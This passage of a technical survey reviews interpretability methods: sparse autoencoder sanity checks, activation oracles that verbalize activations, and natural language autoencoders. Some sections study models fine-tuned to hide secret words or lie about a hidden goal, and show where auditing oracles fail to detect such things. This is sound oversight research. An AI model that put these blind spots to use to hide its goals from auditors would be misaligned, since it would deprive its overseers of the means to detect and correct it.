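### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised-network test to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

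| Version | Word embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings included | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Randomised, embeddings excluded | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Before training | Pythia's original starting values | Pythia's original starting values |
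| Control | A new random vector each time a word occurs | Trained |

They trained a new TopK SAE for each version and layer, with 64 times as many features as the activation has entries and 32 active at once. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test descriptions of them.

The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low on fuzzing, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models got larger. On the largest model, their results overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random versions were also broadly closer to the trained model than to the control on the usual measures of reconstruction.

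The control suggests that the random networks, like the random BERT, preserved information about the words in scrambled form. In the control, a word starts with a different vector each time it appears, so an SAE has no consistent pattern to find.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high scores. One is that the input already has a sparse structure and random layers preserve it. If the input is *x* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, with only a few of the amounts *z*ⱼ above zero, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

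*Wx* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ(*Wd*ⱼ)

The multiplication changes the features' directions but not their amounts, so an SAE can still find the same features afterward. The other explanation is that random layers make their input sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, an SAE could describe the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were noise as when they had a hidden sparse structure. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more for the Pythia results.

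### Single words and broader concepts

The features from random networks look simpler than their scores suggest. Heap and colleagues print nine as examples, and each responds to a single word or piece of a word in the passages that activate it most strongly. One of them, from a model before training, responds to "trainers" whether the word refers to trainers at a tennis club, trainers for medical simulation or trainers made by Asics. Its description covers people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations.

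To measure how far a feature depends on particular words, Heap and colleagues use the entropy of its activation:

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word or word piece *t*, counted over the passages that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the features didn't become more complex in later layers.

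A feature that responds to unrelated words at random has high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The control's features had consistently high entropy and poor descriptions. Unlike the control, the trained model had some features that responded to many different words and still had descriptions that predicted their activations well. These features are better evidence that the model learned something than a high average score, which can come from features that are easy to describe.

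A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made a similar point, that a language model can easily describe a feature that responds to one word and predict when it will be active. The discussion also quotes Anthropic's first SAE paper, from 2023, which includes an experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. That SAE found many single-word features, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues note that automated interpretation distinguished trained from random models in that study. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, but they warn that chess data differ greatly from language.

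Another commenter was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data and not of the model. A feature can belong to both, since a language model has to represent which word it is reading. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE on a random network may faithfully describe the network's computation, which is simple and mostly preserves the structure of the input. A single-word feature can therefore be real without being evidence that the later layers learned anything.

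### Recovering features that are known in advance

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and the right average number active, neither of which anybody knows for a real model.

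In one setting, the features varied widely in frequency, as they seem to in language models. Four SAE architectures each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The frequencies help explain how reconstruction can be so good when most features are missing. They ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. An SAE can therefore reduce its loss a great deal by learning these common features, and it gains little from learning the rarest ones.

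In the other setting every feature was equally frequent, so this explanation doesn't apply. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. A dictionary of the wrong directions can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

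The features in these experiments occurred independently, unlike concepts in language, so the researchers also used a benchmark with correlated features. They measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest match in the dictionary. With 20 active features, this similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, while the explained variance was 77% to 90%.

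### Autoencoders with random parts

No list of true features exists for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions in which part of the SAE is random. All the experiments use a trained language model.

| Baseline | What is random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The features' directions | The encoder, which decides when each feature is active |
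| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting directions, with which the final ones must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | The encoder, and the directions within this limit |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights, which determine what each feature responds to | The thresholds for activity, and the directions |

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing an ordinary SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, most of its directions were still close to their random starting points, but it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

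Besides reconstruction, the comparison covers three tests:

- **Interpretability.** GPT-4o-mini describes a feature and then predicts which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** For a concept such as a profession or a programming language, the researchers find the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. They then train a probe on that feature alone.
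- **Causal editing.** The researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. They train a mask to choose which features to replace.

The baselines came close on all three measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline came close on all three. The detailed results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

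| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder also came close on interpretability. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

Even with the soft-frozen decoder, every feature can move a long way from its random starting direction towards a direction learned from the data. Let *r* be a feature's starting direction and *t* any direction perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*t* is within the limit, and its cosine similarity with *t* is 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given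 true direction has practically no chance of lying within the limit around any of the random starts. This rules out a close match, but a feature could still partly match a true direction and carry useful information.

Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 caps the similarity with *t* at 0.31. At this limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, while causal editing fell only to 0.681 and sparse probing to 0.637. So even a tightly restricted SAE does well on these tests, though it isn't purely random.

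Freezing the decoder is a cleaner test of whether its directions matter. It clearly hurt reconstruction and causal editing but made much less difference to sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that probing held up because the dictionary is so large that almost any concept will correlate with some of its 73,728 features. The encoder may also help, since it learns from a trained model's activations and can respond to real concepts even if the decoder's directions are random.

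The causal editing score also has problems. Its mask is trained, so, like an alignment map, it may be responsible for part of the success. On a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether fully trained or restricted, so the test could show little difference between them.

Across all three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, with three training runs each. Training all the parts usually helps, but often by so little that we can't conclude from a good score alone that the SAE found meaningful directions.

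### What follows if the tests can't tell

The abstract of the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The paper's ICML 2026 abstract makes a narrower claim, that the evaluation metrics are insufficient to certify meaningful features. The experiments with restricted SAEs support the narrower claim. If two SAEs get the same score on a test, the test gives no reason to prefer one, but they may still differ in ways it doesn't measure. Using an entropy measure, Heap and colleagues found such a difference between trained and random models with similar interpretability scores.

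The artificial data come closer to supporting the broader claim, because the researchers could see that the true features were missing there. But that result varied greatly with the architecture. TopK's advantage on the artificial data also didn't carry over to real activations, where restricted TopK SAEs were again competitive with the trained one.

A defender might also say that features are meaningful in groups, even if no single one matches a concept. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time. When they repeated sparse probing with five features per concept, the fully trained SAEs did about 3% to 8% better than the best restricted ones, a gap they consider too small to support the defence. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test.

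### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Even with the same model and data, two SAEs can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds and 131,000 features each shared 30% of their features.

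Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One, with a detection score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average similarity of 0.10. An analyst with only the second SAE would have had no sign that the first feature was missing.

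The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. It was also larger for SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. This may explain why Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reported that their training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a different architecture. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but doesn't give a unique list of the features the model uses.

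An SAE's overall properties can be more stable than its individual features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) repeated its experiments with three random starts and found nearly identical overall results, although the individual features differed.

### The shape each architecture assumes

Different architectures are also built on different assumptions about how concepts are arranged. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) derives these assumptions from the encoder, which determines which activations can switch a feature on. A feature can correspond to a single concept only if the set of these activations has the same shape as the concept's region in activation space.

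In the ReLU encoder above, a feature is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along a line, with cold at −1, mild at 0 and hot at +1. No single ReLU feature on this line can be active only for "mild", because any half-line that contains 0 also contains −1 or +1. The SAE might find features for "not cold" and "not hot" instead, even if the model uses "mild" as a single concept.

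*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that form a continuous curve or surface. A standard SAE represents concepts as directions, so it can capture such a shape only through a group of features that together span it. Other methods treat concepts as points and place landmarks along the shape. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that when researchers know how the concepts are arranged, they design the encoder to suit that arrangement.

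The features an SAE learns can also depend on its seed when the activations form a continuous shape. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, one SAE could learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another could learn directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Any point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two directions from either set, and by symmetry both sets give the same loss. Yet the highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is 0.5, so the two SAEs would count as having no features in common.

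### Features that return

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature of one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models differ, and the matching here compares only the decoder directions.

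Most features returned either in nearly all the SAEs or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returned at least 95% of the time and unstable if it returned at most 5%. Unstable features tended to respond to pieces of words, punctuation and capital letters. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

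The stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of the model. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still hurt the predictions much more.

The unstable features still had some consistent structure. Their directions lay in a region that was similar from one seed to the next and had fewer effective dimensions than the stable features' region. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often find the same part of the activation space but divide it up differently, as in the circle example. In simulations with known features, SAEs also recovered the right region but not the individual features.

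They also built new SAEs from the most reproducible features of many runs. After brief training, these explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs, so choosing stable features needn't make reconstruction worse. With further training, some features became less stable again, which suggests the unstable directions help reconstruction.

A feature that recurs across SAEs is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But its recurrence doesn't show that the language model learned it, because every SAE in the experiment was trained on the same activations with the same objective. A feature for the word "small" would probably also recur across SAEs trained on a network with random weights, since the word has a consistent vector there too. Comparing stable features from trained and random networks would help separate what the model learned from what was already in the text.

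## Does a model trained to answer questions about activations read them?

A language model trained to answer questions about activations (a verbalizer) reads them to some extent, since it can name a secret word that appears nowhere in the text. But many of its correct answers could also come from the input text or from its own knowledge of the world. Researchers label SAE features by giving a language model passages of text, whereas a verbalizer takes in the activation itself, so in principle it could report things that the text leaves out.

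### From a vector to an answer

These methods use two models, often copies of the same one. The target model processes a text, and the researcher records its activations at some layer. The second model, the verbalizer, gets a prompt containing a question and one or more placeholders. As it processes the prompt, the researcher inserts the recorded activations at the placeholder positions, and the verbalizer answers in ordinary language.

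Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbalizer and the target are the same model. It inserts the target's activation into the verbalizer, which completes a phrase such as "The name of the city is". Evaluations usually repeat this for every layer of the verbalizer and count a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer.

LatentQA, from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. The training data are conversations in which the assistant has instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the questions are about details such as its tone.

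In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to a wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional trained weights. Let *v* be the target's activation and *r* the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, after its second layer. The oracle continues with

*r*′ = *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

This scales *v* to the length of *r* and adds it to *r*. If *r* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle can't detect anything that the target stores only in an activation's length.

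The training set has about a million examples. Some come from LatentQA, and others are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In about 600,000 examples, the oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to predict the tokens just before or after them. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

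All the training activations came from the original target models, but the main tests used fine-tuned versions. In one test, copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another, a model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four such tasks, the oracle equalled or beat the best earlier method, even counting methods that only prompt the model.

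### Answers that the input text gives away

Suppose the target processes a sentence about the United States and a researcher asks the verbalizer for the country's currency. The verbalizer could recover the words "United States" from the activation and then answer "dollar" from its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer would be right even if the target never computed anything about dollars.

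Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which they first posted in 2025, tested how much it matters. They call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their first comparison used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. Instead of activations, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question. These are the average accuracies:

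| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Ministral 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| LatentQA | 64 | 61 |
| Input text only | 64 | 68 |

A model without access to the activations did at least as well on average, so a high score on these questions isn't evidence that a verbalizer has extracted privileged information.

The researchers also checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model. When the reconstruction used the activations for all the tokens, Llama again averaged 64%. This method was better than LatentQA at naming the country a food comes from (59% against 45%) and worse at naming an athlete's sport (76% against 84%).

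Reconstructions from a single activation were poorer, and the best combination averaged about 30%. Patchscopes averaged 38%, but it gets many attempts at each question. When the researchers inserted the activation at only one layer, Patchscopes averaged about 10%.

These experiments show that inversion could produce the published scores, but not that the verbalizers work this way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes inversion a separate step: a model turns the activation into text before it receives any question. A user can then check whether an answer needed anything beyond the recovered text.

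Li and colleagues also tried a verbalizer from a different model family. After LatentQA training on Llama's activations, Ministral scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of fact, while Llama scored between 41% and 84% on its own activations. Ministral averaged 68% when given the text, so it could supply many of the answers itself. It evidently failed to extract even the subject of the question from Llama's activations, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether a working verbalizer reports its own knowledge or the other model's.

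### Facts that only one model has learned

A stronger test gives the two models different knowledge. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a collection of biographies of invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target on the biographies, but not the verbalizer. In one version, the details fit the associations of each person's name. A second version shuffles the details among the people, and a third uses made-up names and details. These are the results for the person's country:

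| Version of PersonaQA | Input text only (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LatentQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Details shuffled | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Names and details made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LatentQA apparently scored 72% by guessing the details from the names. On activations from a target trained on shuffled details, the verbalizer's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. With made-up names and details, both verbalization methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts.

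The researchers then trained the verbalizer on made-up biographies too, and its average accuracy rose to 24%. But it averaged 27% when they applied it to a target that had not been trained on the biographies. That target's activations could not have contained the answers, so the correct answers must have come from the verbalizer. Some may have been lucky guesses, because the biographies in the first of these two experiments had at most ten possible values for each attribute.

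A score of zero could also mean that the activations contained little about the person, as Karvonen and colleagues point out when they report their own version of the test. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25% in the experiment where both models had learned the biographies. Karvonen and colleagues gave a fine-tuned target the text "My name is" followed by an invented person's name, then asked an oracle that had never seen the biographies about the person's details. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% for the open-source models (about 5% without oracle training) and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. So the oracles extracted some facts that the text didn't contain, but missed most of them.

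The targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Activations for a name may therefore contain less information about the person than the target's answers to open questions suggest.

### A secret word in the weights

The best evidence that oracles read activations comes from tests with a secret word, which the target learned in fine-tuning and which never appears in the input text. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran this test with 20 words and four oracles. They prompted the target with messages such as "Hint me" and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any hints. Without these activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than one time in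 twenty. The oracles named the word in 22% to 43% of cases when they answered freely.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a related kind of verbalizer, which learns to write descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation. They gave the same text to models with different secret words. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the models received the same text.

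The hidden instructions in Karvonen and colleagues' test are less clear evidence. The prompt contained them in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. An oracle that recovered the encoded text might be able to decode it itself, as the target does.

Models also learn secret words through fine-tuning on a narrow task, which can add nearly the same vector to every activation. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by making ordinary conversations 90% of the fine-tuning data. Even so, an oracle might detect this persistent vector but miss an intermediate result that appears only briefly in an ordinary model's activations.

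*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on models that lie about a hidden goal. The oracle received each model's activations but not the text. Its answers to a yes-or-no question separated lies about the model's own goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, depending on the model. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so differences in wording could account for some of this separation.

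### The same words in a different context

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the public oracles on ordinary Qwen3 models that had no secrets added by fine-tuning. Training rewards an oracle for recovering nearby text, so they designed several tasks where that would not help.

One task used word problems that were either complete or missing a detail, such as the length of a swimming pool. The researchers selected 54 neutral pieces of the target model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the target lacked any information. In one condition, they inserted the neutral words from the complete problem into the target's reasoning about the incomplete one, so the oracle received activations for the same words in a different context.

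| Problem | Source of the neutral words | Oracle reports missing information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 59 |
| Incomplete | Reasoning about the incomplete problem | 78 |
| Incomplete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 57 |

When the words were the same, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing detail. The activations for such neutral words may have contained no information about the problem, in which case no oracle could have found any.

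The oracle also failed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, giving "the number 10" whether the correct result was −8369 or 138. In another task, it had to distinguish ordinary cases from ones where a hint about the user's preference had changed the target's answer but the target's written reasoning didn't mention the hint. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60. A trained probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data.

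In a further task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, which fell to about 5% when the researchers excluded answers that a language model could infer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model had a different reason to reconsider. The oracle gave the new reason in eight of these, each time repeating a keyword from the text just before the activations it received.

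Many answers were too vague to check, and some were clearly made up. For example, while the target worked on a problem about melting ice cubes, the oracle reported that the target was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

The oracle's own knowledge was also a problem when the researchers asked about politically censored topics. It sometimes answered better without any activations, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), a later version of the study, therefore recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

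But the study also contains evidence that oracles read more than the text. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the target's activations, the oracle detected a change before one was visible in the output, while a language model that read only the output detected none. The oracle also did better than a text-only model on multiple-choice questions about why the target reconsidered a step, 66% against 47%, but there were only 15 questions, so the gap is three questions.

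### Blind spots for a concept

Training an oracle on activations from the model it will inspect might seem likely to help. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that it can make the oracle miss the very concept an auditor is looking for. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained oracles on activations from the original model or from one of the copies, using the same questions and answers for all of them. The effect was clearest for copies that had trained only on the secret-word game and willingly gave hints:

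| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word (%) | Word or close associate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A copy with a different secret | 71 | 86 |
| A copy with the same secret | 35 | 51 |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy still assigned high probabilities to other models' secrets. When one target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, this oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the reverse. A likely explanation is that each oracle learned to ignore the secret of the copy it was trained on, because that secret was present throughout the training activations but never needed for the training answers.

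A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle could still identify the hidden word far more often than chance, but the oracle's output often ranked that word low. Removing the oracle's additional weights from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the correct answer, so the training seems to have changed how the oracle turns this information into words.

The probe result needs some caution, because copies fine-tuned on different words may also differ in other ways that a probe could detect. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for probes on the target models, where examples from the same copies appeared in both training and test data. The drop from 94% to 35% doesn't depend on a probe. For models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

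An oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent, even if the oracle has learned the concept and was trained on the right model.

### How confident is the oracle?

An auditor who doesn't know the secret needs a way to tell when to trust an answer. A confidence estimate is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares several ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, using 6,000 questions for each method and oracle.

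The simplest way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100, but the oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time. Researchers can also ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer. If they have a list of the 20 possible words, they can instead compare the probabilities the oracle assigns to them. This method is called forced choice because the answer always comes from the list.

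The AUROC columns below show how well each kind of confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 no better than chance.

| Oracle for | Accuracy, free answer (%) | Accuracy, forced choice (%) | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement of 20 samples | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
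| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43 | 55 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

For Qwen3.6-27B, the stated confidence was higher on average when the answer was wrong. Forced choice was the most accurate method for every oracle. Wrong free answers usually contained none of the 20 words and were often generic, such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice found the right word, so the oracle had extracted more than its written answer showed.

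A real auditor rarely has a list of possible secrets. Agreement between sampled answers can be measured without one, but it shows only how consistent the oracle is, and an oracle can be consistent about something it infers from the text rather than reads from the activations. On the secret-word task, most consistent answers are right because the word can't be inferred from the text.

### Better training and harder questions

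In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to reduce vague and confabulated answers. The most effective change was a new set of questions. A language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it using the activations from the first part. The researchers also trained the oracle on text the target model had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and inserted them more strongly.

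On their benchmark, AObench, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding unsupported details fell at first, then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% with the later changes. The researchers attribute the initial fall to more specific answers. They call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles still confabulate often. The questions make text inversion harder but can't rule it out, because an oracle could recover the first part of the reasoning and predict how it continues.

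Bauer and colleagues also argue that earlier tests underestimated oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so accuracy doesn't reflect differences in the probability they give to "Yes". On a task of detecting answers that flatter the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the poor result Jakkli and colleagues found on a similar task, because their score of 0.60 was an AUROC.

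The original oracle also did better with more activations on questions about why a model reconsidered a step. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than that of a model that had the full text.

Some newer oracles take in still more activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) inserts activations from every layer of the target into the corresponding layer of the oracle. However, this includes the early layers, where the input words are easiest to recover.

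*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trains an oracle on an image generator's activations and asks it about the finished picture. The test questions separate the two kinds of information. Some can be answered from the prompt. For example, "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell" states what the person is repairing. Other questions concern details that the prompt leaves open and that emerge only as the picture forms. Recovering the prompt isn't enough to answer these, although an oracle could still guess details typical of such a scene.

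## Does a text from which an activation can be rebuilt describe it?

An activation can be rebuilt from a text that makes false claims about it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026, learn to put activations into words by trying to rebuild the activations from those words. Their explanations have helped auditors find real problems in language models, but many of the explanations' details are wrong, and reconstruction quality is a poor guide to which details are wrong.

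### From an activation to text and back

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need to be asked questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it as a pair of language models that both start as copies of the target model. The pair works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the code in the middle is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of active features. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

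The verbalizer receives the activation *h* in its prompt, as an oracle does, and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that produced *h*. It receives the explanation but not *h*, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate *ĥ*. Training adjusts both models to minimise

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

with every activation scaled to length one. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

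FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gives the best constant guess, *h̄*, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it outputs sampled words, which training cannot adjust directly. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

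Without initial training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers first trained both models on activations paired with summaries. They prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write each summary from the text before the activation, saying what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

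Claude never had access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses, based on the text, about what another model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NLAs with different initial training reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

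To check whether better reconstruction brings more informative explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they could predict some of the information in the activation. The explanations of three Claude models improved on these tests during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores can therefore show that one NLA is more informative than another, but they don't rule out text inversion. An explanation is too short to copy all of a long input, though some quote sentences from it.

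### A perfect score with the labels swapped

Imagine a network that reads product reviews and has only two activations: (1, 0) for a favourable review and (0, 1) for an unfavourable one. Two NLAs explain them:

| Review | Activation | Explanation from NLA 1 | Explanation from NLA 2 | Rebuilt activation, either NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (1, 0) | "The writer is pleased" | "The writer is annoyed" | (1, 0) |
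| Unfavourable | (0, 1) | "The writer is annoyed" | "The writer is pleased" | (0, 1) |

NLA 2 swaps the labels, but its reconstructor has learned to turn "annoyed" into (1, 0) and "pleased" into (0, 1). Both NLAs rebuild every activation perfectly (an FVE of 1), so the training objective does not favor NLA 1. NLA 2's explanations contain all the information about the reviews, since anyone who knew about the swap could recover it, but a reader who took the words in their ordinary sense would be wrong every time.

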